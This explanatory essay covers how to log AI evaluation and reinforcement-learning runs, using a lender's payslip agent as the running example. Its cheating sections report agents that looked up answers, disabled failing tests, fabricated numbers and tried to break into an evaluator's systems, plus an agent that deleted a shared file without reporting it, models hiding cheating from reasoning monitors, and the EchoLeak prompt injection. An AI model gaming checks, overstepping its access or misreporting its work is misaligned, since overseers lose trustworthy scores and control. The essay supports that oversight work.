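Temperature controls how randomly a language model picks its words, and tokens are the word fragments it reads and writes. The tool budget is the number of tool calls the agent may make before it has to answer. An agent with a budget of ten can open the second payslip and check its arithmetic, but with a budget of two it may have to guess. EvalEval, a coalition of evaluation researchers, has a guide that lists similar settings for people to disclose when they publish scores, including the reasoning budget, the output length, the number of attempts and the version of the evaluation software.

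Batzner and colleagues compared two agent programs, Claude Code and CORE-Agent, on CORE-Bench Hard, a test for agents. Claude Code was cheaper with both Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, but switching to it from CORE-Agent raised accuracy substantially for one of the models and lowered it for the other. A table with only model names and scores could not show this result.

The metric also needs an exact definition. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts a text, and lower is better. Batzner and colleagues calculated it for the model Llama-2-7B with two common tools and got 5.47 and 8.79. The total prediction error was identical, but one tool divided it by the number of tokens and the other by the number of words. If only the scores are recorded, someone who sees 5.47 followed by 8.79 may later conclude that the model has got much worse.

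The scorer changes too. If the lender replaces doc-checker 1.4 with a stricter version, the agent's score will fall even though the agent hasn't changed. If the lender has stored the agent's outputs, it can rescore them with the new version and compare old and new answers by the same standard. If it has kept only the totals, it would have to run the old agent again, and by then the supplier may have withdrawn the agent's language model.

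### Why totals are not enough

Suppose the current document agent reads 140 of the 200 payslips correctly and a proposed new version reads 148, a difference of four percentage points. Before switching, the lender should ask how much that difference could vary by chance if it had used 200 other payslips of the same kind. The standard error measures this variation.

From the totals alone, the engineers have to treat the two results as if they came from separate sets of payslips. They add the variances of the two scores and take the square root:

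√(0.70 × 0.30 / 200 + 0.74 × 0.26 / 200) ≈ 0.045

The difference is smaller than its own standard error, so it tells the lender very little.

The item records contain more information. Suppose they show that both versions read 130 payslips correctly and both failed on 42. Only the current version got another 10 right, and only the new one got another 18. The 172 payslips on which the two agree cancel out, and the uncertainty comes from the 28 on which they differ:

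√(28 − (18 − 10)² / 200) / 200 ≈ 0.026

The lender would need about 580 payslips instead of 200 to get the same precision from totals. The difference is now about one and a half standard errors, still short of the two that researchers usually ask for, so a careful engineer would test more payslips before announcing an improvement.

The lender can also use the records to find the 10 payslips that only the current version reads correctly. If all 10 belong to people with two jobs, the new version is better on average but worse for that group, which the lender could not learn from the totals of 140 and 148 alone.

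### Shared formats

Evaluators have begun to agree on how to store such records. Inspect, an open-source evaluation tool from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), writes a log for every evaluation it runs. The log includes the task, the model, the creation time and the generation settings, followed by each sample with its input, output and target. A status field shows whether the evaluation finished or stopped with an error, which is useful because a run that crashes halfway can still record a respectable score on the first half of the questions.

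Inspect writes logs either as plain text or in a compact format, which is now the default. AISI's *Log Files* describes the plain-text version as much larger on disk and slow to open in Inspect's viewer above 50 megabytes. Because full logs get so big, Inspect also has a command that reads only the header and skips the samples, as AISI's *inspect log* explains. Both options make logs easier to store or read without removing any item records.

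Every Eval Ever, from Batzner and colleagues, is a format for evaluation results from any tool. An optional companion file holds the individual prompts, outputs and scores. The project supplies converters for three popular tools: Inspect, HELM and lm-eval-harness. Each run has its own identifier, so a collection can keep two conflicting scores for the same model. Nobody may edit a record once the project has accepted it, and corrections go through a separate procedure.

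The format allows fields to be left blank, which IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* presents as a way to keep valuable data in the system. By May 2026 the collection held more than 200,000 results in 31 source formats, and 98% of them lacked usable information on which service had run the model. Averaged across the formats, only 23% of entries included the temperature. Strict rules would have excluded most of these results, but many of those the project accepted are hard to compare.

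Batzner and colleagues reran three models on fourteen benchmarks from HELM and compared each answer with the official one. On one benchmark, the official records for a model called Pythia contained empty answers, each scored zero, because of a fault in how the official run had served the model. The new run produced real answers and slightly better scores. On another benchmark, the two runs had picked different questions because a change in the data software had reordered the rows. Without item records, both problems would have looked like ordinary disagreement in the totals. On a third benchmark, agreement was about 92%, roughly what one would expect from a model that picks words partly at random.

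Converting between formats can lose information without anyone noticing. To avoid this, Transluce, a research lab, made its converter for one trajectory format stop with an error if a run contains something it can't represent, such as an image, instead of saving an approximation.

### Cheating that came to light in stored runs

An agent can get a correct score without doing the task, contrary to what the argument has assumed so far. It can find the answer online, tamper with a test or satisfy the scorer in some other way that its designers didn't intend. Researchers call this cheating or reward hacking, and the score alone doesn't show whether it happened.

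In late 2025 CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, used a language model to search evaluation logs it had collected for other purposes, and people then checked the cases the model found. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles whose answers are secret strings, GPT-5 had found solutions online three times and o3 once. Agents had also found one answer in a configuration file that CAISI had left accessible to them. On CVE-Bench, agents are supposed to exploit a particular software flaw. In one task the flaw would have sent the server into an endless loop, but the scorer checked only whether the server had stopped responding, and GPT-4o made it stop by flooding it with random data.

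CAISI found few such cases. On SWE-bench Verified, which has agents repair real software, o4-mini passed 5 of 498 tasks with code that satisfied the tests without properly fixing the problem, for example by disabling the check that was failing. But CAISI found these cases in old data, by asking a question nobody had in mind when the runs took place. If it had kept only the scores, it would have had to pay to repeat the runs, and some of the models might no longer have been available.

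Stored runs can expose broken tasks as well. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a cybersecurity task that AISI had accidentally misconfigured, leaving no honest solution. The run would have been scored as a plain failure, but the agent had run code on an outside service to try to break into AISI's evaluation systems, and had set off a security alert. Every model that AISI tested for cheating tried to cheat at least some of the time. AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because its automatic monitor may miss cases.

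Later audits found much more cheating than CAISI had. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs individually. Under the ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Kouremetis contrasts this with an earlier finding by NIST, of which CAISI is part, of cheating in 0.3% of Cybench logs. Kouremetis's headline figure of 37.1% is the share of passes that involved cheating, so it isn't directly comparable with NIST's share of all logs. As a share of all ordinary runs, passes that involved cheating made up about 15%, roughly fifty times NIST's rate. However, the two studies used different models and different methods of checking.

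Cheating can also change which model looks best. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) compares several agents on 97 tasks. Anthropic's Opus had 22 recorded passes and OpenAI's GPT-Sol had 21, but one of Opus's passes and 10 of GPT-Sol's were dishonest. Without those, Opus had 21 passes and GPT-Sol had 11.

The most common offence in this audit was fabrication. The agent gave a number that matched the right answer but appeared in nothing it had read and in no output from code it had run. An auditor can establish this only from a log of everything the agent read and every result it got. To test the detector, the researchers planted correct answers in runs it had cleared. It flagged 36 of the 38 runs in which the number had no source, and only 2 of the 45 in which code had produced it.

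*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* also gives a good reason to record when a verdict is missing. Google's Gemini was found to have cheated in 25.8% of all its runs, or 36.2% of the runs with a verdict. If it had cheated in every run without one, the rate would have been 54.6%. A log that omitted those runs would have led readers to the 36.2% figure and hidden the range from 25.8% to 54.6%.

A record of what the agent did isn't always enough to detect cheating. *BenchShield* (2026) reports a test in which a language model looked for cheating in 40 runs, with access to the task, the agent's actions and the result. It missed 65% of the cheating and wrongly flagged 62.5% of the honest runs, which is worse than chance. Forty runs is a small sample, and a better judge might do better. But the job is hard because the effect of an action can depend on how the run is scored. Editing a test file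 is harmless if the scorer restores the file before marking, as happened in some of CAISI's runs, and decisive if it doesn't. To tell which case applies, the judge needs the scorer's source code, the task's configuration and a record of how the result became a score.

*SWE-Marathon* (2026) partly follows this approach. For each of 1,300 attempts at very long programming tasks, its auditors gave a language model the full run and the scorer's output, and had it assign a suspicion score from 0 to 1. A score around 0.3 meant a first suspicious move, such as opening a solution file, and 0.85 or above meant the finished work contained a deliberate way round the scorer. Storing a graded score lets later readers set their own cut-off, as storing a raw confidence does for a loan decision.

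Reasoning traces are of limited help. AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning, and that when asked afterwards, they described what they had done as wrong less than half of the time. If a lender uses an agent to read payslips, the file the agent opened and the figure it extracted are better evidence than the agent's own account.

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, has had a public league table of cheating by AI models, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, since December 2026. It gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. At the high end, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

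The gap between the best and worst models is far too wide to be noise, but the order among the better models is less certain. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, and the upper end almost reaches Gemini 4 Neon's score. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data, but this also means outsiders can't reread the runs as CAISI reread its own.

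Faisal describes a Gray Swan scenario in which an agent is told to free up space in storage shared by several teams. An agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. A log of only the result would show a completed task and plenty of free space. To see the problem, an engineer would need a record of the step where the agent deleted the file and of who was using the file at the time.

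## The reinforcement-learning view: record every step of every episode

Reinforcement-learning researchers would have kept the step in which that agent deleted the file, because they keep every step. They use logs to train and test policies as well as to check on them. An episode recorded while training one policy may later help to train another, and researchers rarely know in advance which parts of it they will need.

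Ramos, Girgin and colleagues (2021) made this a principle for storing data in *RLDS*, a format for recorded episodes with tools for making and reading them. Researchers may choose which episodes to keep, but should store those complete and in order, "without making any assumption on how the dataset is going to be used". Ramos and colleagues objected to the common practice of sharing logs as loose pairs of a situation and an action. Such pairs are enough to train a policy that imitates the old one, but they lose the order of events. If the lender kept its credit-limit data this way, it might have one row in which a customer was two payments behind and another in which the rule raised the limit, with no way to tell which came first.

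### What a step contains

Each step in RLDS has an observation, an action, the reward that resulted from the action, and a discount, the factor by which later rewards count for less. It also has three flags, for whether the step is the first of its episode, whether it is the last, and whether the environment treats it as a real ending. With a discount of 0.99 a month, account 5112 would look like this:

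```
step | observation         | action          | reward | discount | first | last | terminal
1    | balance 0, late 0   | set limit 1,000 | 0.00   | 0.99     | yes   | no   | no
2    | balance 420, late 0 | keep limit      | 5.10   | 0.99     | no    | no   | no
...
14   | account closed      | -               | -      | -        | no    | yes  | yes
```

The final row has only an observation, because the policy had nothing left to decide.

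In this layout a reward sits beside the action that earned it. Other formats put it in the next row, beside the observation that followed. A program that reads the second layout as if it were the first will credit each month's income to the following month's decision without crashing. RLDS includes tools for shifting the fields, but the user has to know which layout the data uses.

In practice, recording "everything" means recording whatever passes between the agent and its environment. This leaves some things out, because somebody always decides what the agent gets to observe. EnvLogger, the recording tool that Ramos and colleagues released with RLDS, wraps the environment and records each observation and action, so researchers don't have to change the agent. They can also attach other data to a step, an episode or the whole dataset, such as the weights of the policy that produced an episode.

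This extra data matters more as the log gets older. A later reader needs to know which agent acted, the versions of its policy and environment, and the random seed. Minari, the newer library that the lender's sample episode was modelled on, has standard places for much of this. A Minari dataset can include the environment's specification, any software that modified the environment, the versions of the packages it ran on and a link to the code that generated the data.

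Younis and colleagues added these fields because D4RL, the most widely used benchmark for learning from logged episodes, depends on unmaintained simulator software, and its creators didn't store their generation settings with the data. Younis and colleagues rebuilt its tasks on current software, but the new data differs from the old. Two of the six algorithms they tested score higher on the rebuilt maze tasks than on the originals, especially in the large mazes, so researchers can't compare new scores directly with published ones.

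Minari still accepts a dataset described only by a name, because it counts the episodes and steps itself and makes the other descriptive fields optional. This makes it easy to contribute data, including data that nobody can regenerate. The lender can't regenerate its data, so it should also log what changed around each customer, such as the card's interest rate and the version of the billing software.

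### What the agent saw and what was true

An observation is usually only part of the environment's true state. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) built a simulated world of 96 by 96 cells in which an agent searches for food and water while avoiding predators. The agent sees a window of 9 by 11 cells, about 1% of the map, along with its own health, hunger, thirst and energy.

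The researchers logged the environment's variables, the agent's actions and the activity of its neural network at every step. By plotting the agent's position, they found that it first explored in widening loops and later went straight back to places where it had found food. The agent's observations included only the surrounding cells, not its position on the map, so its path would have been much harder to recover from a log of observations alone.

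The lender can never log a customer's full state the way a simulator can log its own. If a cardholder loses their job in March, the log may contain no sign of it until a late payment in May. But the lender can store each observation exactly as the policy received it. Suppose payments reach the policy's database two days late, so the policy cuts the limit of someone who paid on time. If the lender later overwrites the record with the corrected payment date, an analyst will find a limit cut with no apparent reason. A new policy trained on the corrected records would also learn to rely on information it won't have when it makes a decision.

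Minari's Atari datasets depart from this rule on purpose. The agents that played the games saw small grey images, but the datasets contain the original colour frames so that researchers can process them as they like. This works because anyone who knows exactly how the original software converted the frames can recreate what the agents saw.

When there are several agents, the log must record each agent's observation and action, a separate reward for each agent wherever their rewards differ, and the order in which they acted. Each agent is also part of the others' environment, which is another reason to record the document agent's version with each of the scoring model's decisions.

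### An episode that ended and one that was cut off

Account 5112's episode ended when the customer closed the account. If the lender exports its data on 30 November, most accounts will still be open, and RLDS would flag their final rows as last but not terminal.

The difference between an ending and a cut-off affects training because many algorithms learn how much reward to expect from each situation onwards, which they call its value. For each step they calculate a target:

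target = reward + discount × value of the next situation

If an agent earns a reward of 1 at every step forever, with a discount of 0.9, the value of its state is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If its episode stops and the log records a real ending, no reward can follow, so the last step's target is 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1. If the log instead records a cut-off, the agent would have continued, so the target is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10.

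A wrong flag therefore changes the target tenfold, and the error spreads backwards through the episode because each step's target uses the value of the next. The value ten steps before a cut-off would be about 6.9 instead of 10 if the log wrongly marked the cut-off as an ending. At the lender, this mistake would train the policy as if every open account stopped earning money in November. The opposite mistake would credit closed accounts with years of income they will never earn.

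Some tasks have no obvious episodes. Younis and colleagues concede that Minari's format fits poorly with tasks that go on indefinitely, and managing a credit card account is nearly such a task. The lender could store each account year by year, as long as it flags every year-end as a cut-off and can rejoin the yearly records.

### Why the probability has to be stored

A policy often chooses partly at random so that its owner can learn what other actions would have led to. The logged probability is the policy's probability of choosing the action it took, recorded when it made the choice. It takes only a few bytes to store, and without it the lender may badly misjudge the effect of changing the policy.

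Suppose the lender wants to know what would happen if it raised every customer's limit. Its current policy raises limits with a probability of 0.5 for customers with strong finances and 0.1 for customers with weak ones. The log covers 100 of each:

| Customers | Probability of a raise | Limits raised | Repaid | Repaid ÷ probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 strong | 0.5 | 50 | 45 | 90 |
| 100 weak | 0.1 | 10 | 3 | 30 |
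| **All 200** | | **60** | **48** | **120** |

Of the 60 customers whose limits went up, 48 (80%) repaid. That rate is far too high as a forecast for all customers, because five in six of these 60 were strong, compared with half of all customers. Dividing each customer's result by the logged probability of a raise corrects for this. Each strong customer with a raise then counts as two strong customers, and each weak one as ten weak ones. The weighted total is 120 repayments from 200 customers, or 60%, which is correct when half the customers repay 90% of the time and the other half 30%.

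With only two groups, the lender could have averaged each group separately and got the same result. A real policy might use forty features of each customer, which would put almost every customer in a group of one. The logged probability still works, because it summarises how all forty features affected the policy's choice.

Written generally, the estimate for a new policy π, from n decisions made by an old policy μ, is:

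(1/n) · Σ [π(a | x) / μ(a | x)] · r

Here x is the observation, a is the action the old policy took and r is the reward. In the example, the new policy always raises the limit, so π is 1 for the 60 customers whose limit was raised and 0 for the other 140. Those 140 still count towards n, so the lender also has to log decisions to do nothing. The formula fails if the old policy never took an action that the new one would take. If weak customers had never received a raise, no weighting could show how they would have repaid after one.

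The lender could also store the policy and calculate the probabilities when it needs them. *RL4RS* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2021) does this with logs from a shop inside a game by the Chinese company NetEase. Each record points to a file with the structure and weights of the model in use at the time. The stored policy also provides the probabilities of the actions it didn't take. However, this only works if the analyst can reproduce both the inputs and the calculation exactly, which is difficult.

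### The variance problem

Weighting removes the bias from the lender's estimate but makes it much noisier. If four weak customers had repaid instead of three, the estimate would have risen from 60% to 65%. Its standard error is about ten percentage points, compared with under three if the lender had raised all 200 limits and waited. The lender would need thirteen times as many logged customers to match the precision of that experiment, but using logged data avoids lending more to a hundred people with weak finances.

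A common remedy is to cap the weights. With a cap of 5, each weak customer who repaid would count for five instead of ten. The lender's estimate would fall to 52.5%, and its standard error to between six and seven points. The lender would accept a known bias in exchange for less noise. It could try several caps only if it had stored the original probabilities.

The problem grows quickly over a whole episode, because an episode's weight is the product of its steps' weights. Suppose the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take each action in a 14-step episode. The episode's weight is then 2^14, or 16,384, and one customer's account could determine the entire result. This kind of estimate needs the logged probabilities, but for long episodes they are often not enough.

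### Records for training a language model

Companies now also train language models by reinforcement learning. The model works on a task, sometimes calling tools, and a grader scores the result. Training software then adjusts the model to make text with above-average scores more likely. A separate program usually generates the text, so the training software depends on what that program recorded.

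Suppose the lender trains a small language model of its own to read payslips. One attempt might leave this record:

```
episode            payslip-3107, attempt 3
environment        payslip-training 1.8 | seed 4471
token identifiers  785, 7911, 374, ... (412 in all)
log-probabilities  -0.02, -0.31, -0.00, ...
policy version     1200 for tokens 1-260 | 1201 for tokens 261-412
reward parts       income correct 0.0 | format correct 0.2
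total reward       0.2
grader             doc-checker 1.4 | output: "income does not match"
ended              model finished its answer
```

Software stores the logarithm of each probability because the probability of a long text is too small to handle conveniently. A logarithm of −0.31 corresponds to a probability of 0.73.

Two existing formats cover different parts of this. The Agent Trajectory Interchange Format (ATIF) is meant for both debugging and training. According to Harbor's *Agent Trajectory Format (ATIF)*, version 1.3 added token identifiers for the model's output, and version 1.4 added them for its input. Code from Go (2026), the programming-language project, defines the format's fields. rLLM, a library for training language-model agents, has its own structure, in which an episode contains a separate trajectory for each agent's role.

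| Information | ATIF | rLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Token identifiers and log-probabilities | Optional | Yes |
| Tool calls and their results | Separate fields, linked by an identifier | General fields for actions and observations |
| Time of each step | Optional | No field |
| Name and version of the agent | Yes | Role name only |
| Policy version for each token | No field | No field |
| Reward | No field | For each step and each trajectory |
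| Reason for ending | No field | Yes |
| Several agents | Trajectories nested inside one another | One trajectory for each role |

Both formats have open-ended fields where developers can put whatever is missing. But two developers may name the same thing differently, which makes a shared format much less useful. The lender could use ATIF for its document agent in operation, where no one calculates a reward, but would have to add several fields to use it for training.

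### Why the text alone is not enough

Each token has a number, and the same text can correspond to more than one series of numbers. vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift* gives the example of "HAVING", which a model might generate as "H" and "AVING". If the log contains only the text, the training software may later split it into "HAV" and "ING" and train the model on tokens it never generated. Since version 0.10.2, vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, can return the token numbers with the text.

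Tool calls can cause a more troublesome difference, because software often parses the model's request to a tool and rewrites it, which may alter the spacing or even repair a mistake. If a mistake is repaired, the log contains a correct request where the model wrote a faulty one, and training can't remove a fault that isn't in the data. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) and *ProRL Agent* (2026) both treat text as an unreliable source for training. *ProRL Agent* uses token numbers as its main record and passes them on unchanged, together with their probabilities from generation.

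It is less clear how much harm the splitting does by itself. In *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, Dong and Qin (2026) split about 4% of the tokens in a small model's answers without changing the text. This shifted the model's update a little over half as far as using entirely different answers would have. The effect is large, but real re-encoding altered at most 0.08% of tokens in their tests. They also trained pairs of models, one on the original tokens and one with 10% of the tokens split. The model trained on the original tokens finished ahead in 14 of 18 pairs, but the average difference in accuracy was small enough to be chance.

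These tests didn't include the rewriting of tool calls, so they probably understate the problem for agents. The token numbers take little space to store. At four bytes for each token number and four for each log-probability, a 32,000-token episode needs about a quarter of a megabyte.

### When two programs disagree about a probability

The lender could recalculate a probability from a stored policy if its software always gave the same result, but software for language models often doesn't. The programs that generate text and those that train the model do the same calculation with different rounding and in a different order, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that the mismatch is worst in models that send each token through a few of many specialised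 sub-networks, called experts. A tiny difference in the calculation can change which experts handle the token.

The mismatch is small on average, but it can be far larger for a few tokens. *How Much Training-Inference Mismatch Can On-Policy Distillation Tolerate?* (2026) measures an average of 0.0008 nats per token for a standard setup, where zero means that the two programs agree exactly. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example in which the generating program wrote "The problem states that", while the training program assigned a higher probability to a colon and a new line than to "that".

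The same paper compares an ordinary generating program with one rebuilt to match the training program exactly. With the ordinary program, a 30-billion-parameter model improved until about step 280, and then its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255. With the matching program, the reward kept rising and reached 0.753. Because the mismatch was the only difference between the runs, this is strong evidence that a mismatch alone can ruin training.

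Storing the original probability reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. In a second experiment, on a smaller model, the matched run kept its reward at around 0.93. The reward eventually collapsed to almost zero when the training program recalculated the old probabilities, but it dropped to roughly 0.4 and stayed above zero when the program used the logged ones. The problem remained because the training program was still improving the model according to its own calculations, and the model behaved differently when the other program ran it.

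Researchers can reduce the damage by weighting each token by the ratio of the two probabilities, as in the lender's example. These weights have the same variance problem, so most researchers cap them. *Motif 3* (2026), a technical report on a language model, gives a range of 0.2 to 5. Yu and colleagues use a cap that tightens as the model becomes more confident in a token, and stress that the generating program must record the raw probability when it samples the token. Rounding in the stored value can also matter. Without a lower limit, their cap became finer than the precision of the log-probabilities and acted on rounding errors, and average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell from 34.8% to 29.0%.

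### Which version of the model wrote it

To save time, companies often run generation and training at the same time, so the model changes while it is working on long tasks. *Li²SAO* (2026) describes a system that pauses an unfinished answer, loads the new weights and continues from the same place. Two versions of the model then produce a single answer, as in the payslip record above.

A single version number for each episode would hide this. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) therefore has the generating program record a version and a log-probability for every token. The training system described in RadixArk's *Miles v0.1* (2026) labels each group of attempts with the oldest model version that contributed to any of them, so it never treats old data as newer than it is. Before training, the system drops groups that are too old.

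The stored probabilities offer another way to filter old data. In *FlashREINFORCE*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measure how much the model's probability for each token has changed since generation, and discard the whole episode if the average change is too large. In their comparison, accuracy stopped improving after about 4,000 updates without the filter but continued to improve with it. A version number alone isn't enough for this filter, because one update may change the model much more than another.

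### Rewards that rise for the wrong reason

The record of the payslip attempt lists each part of the reward separately because the total can rise while the model gets worse. Suppose the lender gives 1 point for the right income and 0.2 for the right format. At first the model gets the income right in 40% of attempts and the format in 50%, for an average reward of 0.50. Later it gets the income right in 38% and the format every time, for an average of 0.58. A chart of total reward would show progress, even though the model now reads payslips slightly less well.

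Models cheat during training as well as in evaluations. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes a case at OpenAI, which was training a reasoning model to write code that had to pass tests. A second language model read the first one's reasoning and actions during training and found two tricks. In one, the code ended the program with a success signal before all the tests had run. In the other, it raised an exception that made the testing software skip the tests. Anyone who saw only the reward would mistake both for success.

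The second model caught much more of this cheating when it could read the reasoning traces than when it could see only the actions. Reasoning traces were less useful in AISI's evaluations, where models often cheated without mentioning it. The two findings may be connected, because when OpenAI also penalised the model being trained for reasoning that revealed cheating, it learned to cheat without writing about it. A company that wants to use reasoning traces as evidence should therefore be very cautious about rewarding or punishing what the traces contain.

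Recording the grader's output also helps engineers catch errors in the grader itself. If doc-checker 1.4 rejects every payslip with a comma in the income, the reward of zero looks like the model's mistake. With the grader's explanation and the model's answer both stored, an engineer could notice the pattern and rescore the old episodes.

### What a summary leaves out

One objection to recording every step is the storage it requires. A company could instead log only the average reward, episode length and a few other statistics, which would fit in a spreadsheet.

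Summaries can miss serious failures even when the model isn't cheating. Hu and colleagues changed only how their method averages over long and short answers. After 150 updates, the reward had barely moved, but 45.3% of answers were being cut off by the length limit and the model could no longer learn properly. In another comparison, a model trained with GRPO, a common method, stopped using its Python tool within about 200 steps. It still beat the tool-using model on one of three mathematics benchmarks, by 32.3% to 28.8%, though it did worse on average.

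A chart of tool calls or unfinished answers would have shown either failure, and an engineer can make one afterwards if full episodes were recorded. In the foraging world of Simmons-Edler and colleagues, an agent gets the same reward at every step as long as its health, food, water and energy are all above half. An agent that hides in a corner and one that explores the whole map could therefore have identical reward curves for a while, and an engineer would need their recorded paths to tell them apart.

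### How much storage this takes

Ordinary reinforcement learning produces little data. Minari's public collection holds 55 million steps in 56 gigabytes, or about one kilobyte per step. At that rate, a lender making one decision a month for each of 100,000 cardholders would produce 1.2 gigabytes a year. Images take more space. Minari can compress them as JPEGs, but this discards some detail, so it doesn't fully follow the rule of keeping everything.

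Language models produce far more data. In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) had two models play 303 text-based games, 25 times each. The smaller model read and wrote an average of 2.15 million tokens per episode. The larger one averaged 596,000 because it needed fewer turns. At eight bytes per token, an episode by the smaller model would take up about 17 megabytes. They also trained that model on 102,400 episodes. If those were equally long, the complete log would take up about 1.8 terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive.

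Much of that would probably be repetition, because an agent's software often resends the whole conversation to the model at every turn. The smaller model took 73 turns on average. If each turn resent everything before it and added about the same amount, storing only the new tokens would shrink the log by a factor of 37, to around 50 gigabytes, without losing anything.

Records of which experts handled each token are harder to justify. Miles can store them so that the training program can use the same experts. They take about 60 megabytes for an episode of 32,000 tokens, roughly 240 times as much as the token numbers and probabilities combined. For 102,400 such episodes, they would take roughly six terabytes. RadixArk leaves the feature optional and switched it off in its own main demonstration, partly because other mismatches may limit its benefit when generation and training run at the same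 time. A company that uses it could delete the expert records after each update and keep the rest of the episode.

The lender doesn't need token probabilities for the document agent it rents from a supplier, because it isn't training that model. For its credit-limit policy, it needs to record every monthly decision, including those that left the limit unchanged, with the observation, the probability of the chosen action, the policy version and the income that followed. Storing these records costs almost nothing, but they would also show, month by month, how 100,000 people handle their debts.

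## The investigators' view: record enough to rebuild a single decision

Incident investigators start from one bad outcome and work backwards. The log's contents depend on choices made months or years earlier, usually by an engineer who had other uses in mind and will have no part in the investigation.

Aviation deals with this problem by having aircraft record a great deal, whether or not anyone expects to need it. Winfield and Jirotka proposed the same for robots and autonomous systems in *The case for an ethical black box* (2017). The box would continuously record sensor data and relevant parts of the machine's internal state, so that investigators could find out how and why the machine caused an accident. In *Back to Robot Coding part 2* (Robohub, 2021), Winfield describes the proposal as covering "all robots (and AIs)".

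### The ethical black box

*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) later set out a draft standard. The box records what the robot's sensors detect, the commands its software sends to the motors, the positions the motors reach, and the robot's decisions, ideally with the reasons for them. Comparing the commands with the positions lets an investigator distinguish a bad decision from a motor that failed to carry out a command. Data flows only from the robot to the box, so the recorder can't affect the robot. Each entry includes the time on both the robot's clock and the box's, in case they differ. The lender's clocks could also differ, because its document agent and scoring model may run on different companies' servers.

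The draft makes most of this optional. Each entry in the box must include the time and a checksum (a number used to detect corrupted data), but a manufacturer can leave out the sensor readings, the motor commands and even the decisions and still comply. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) had already acknowledged that researchers still needed to work out what the box should record, how often and over what period.

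When the box is full, it overwrites its oldest entries. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) reports that aircraft recorders do the same after 17 to 25 hours, and that a car's recorder may hold only 30 seconds. Overwriting works for crashes because people notice them at once and can save the recorder. But the applicant in case 20817 complained after eleven months, and a 25-hour recorder would have overwritten the record of the decision by the next afternoon.

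*Robot Accident Investigation* also works through an invented accident in which an elderly woman, Rose, falls in her kitchen and her care robot doesn't call for help. The robot's box shows that the robot kept losing its connection to the hub that supplied data for detecting falls, that its camera data was faulty, and that it had asked aloud for help with the connection. The box contains no record of the fall and doesn't show what damaged the sensors. The investigators work that out by interviewing a cleaner who wiped the robot with disinfectant every week.

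The same people invented the accident and the evidence, so the example doesn't test the method, but it does illustrate why investigators want complete records. They list what should have happened but didn't, such as the robot's alarm, along with what did happen. A missing entry is evidence that something didn't happen only if the recorder would have captured it had it happened.

### Matching log entries to causes

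Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, apply methods from aviation and other safety-critical industries to AI agents. These methods treat an accident as the end of a chain of causes, and the framework sorts those causes into three groups:

- **System factors** are present every time the agent runs. They include its training, its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and its scaffolding, the ordinary code that connects the model to users and tools.
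- **Contextual factors** belong to the occasion, such as an unclear task, a broken tool or misleading information.
- **Cognitive errors** are failures to notice something, understand it, choose well or carry out the choice. The term describes the agent's visible behaviour and doesn't imply that it thinks like a person.

Suppose the applicant behind 20817 has two jobs and the document agent counted the income from only one. This could have several causes, each needing a different fix. The scaffolding may have given the agent only the newest file, which would be a system factor. The other payslip may have been a blurred photo that the agent's tools couldn't read, which would be a contextual factor. Or the agent may have received both payslips and mistaken them for two months' pay from the same job, which would be a cognitive error.

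Ezell and colleagues match each kind of log entry to the factors it can reveal. Applied to the lender, the main entries are these:

| Log entry | Bears on | What it could show about 20817 |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | System | Whether the instructions covered people with two jobs |
| Scaffolding logs | System | Whether both files reached the model |
| User's messages | Context | Whether the applicant mentioned a second job |
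| Outside information | Context | What the payslips contained |
| Tool versions, states and errors | Context | Whether the file reader failed |
| Reasoning trace | All three | Whether the model mentioned both payslips |
| Outputs and actions | All three | Which files the agent opened |
| Times and identifiers | All three | Which events belonged to this application, and in what order |

The entries that bear on all three factors may not distinguish between them, even though they look the most valuable. An output of 2,150 euros, for example, fits all three explanations. The scaffolding log is narrower, but it could rule out the first explanation immediately.

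In 2025 researchers found a vulnerability called EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but Ezell and colleagues could not tell from public information whether Copilot had mistaken the instructions for a genuine request or had recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. An investigator would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the outputs and the reasoning trace to find out, and to judge whether the fix was adequate.

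They advise storing, by default, the complete inputs and outputs of the model and every other component, including filters, the code that interprets the model's answers, and any second model that checks the first. Each entry should have a time, anonymised user and session identifiers, and the component's identity. They also want the state of each tool recorded before, during and after use, because the agent's own log may not show it. For example, a browser agent might log screenshots of each page, but these wouldn't show what the user had agreed to in an earlier session.

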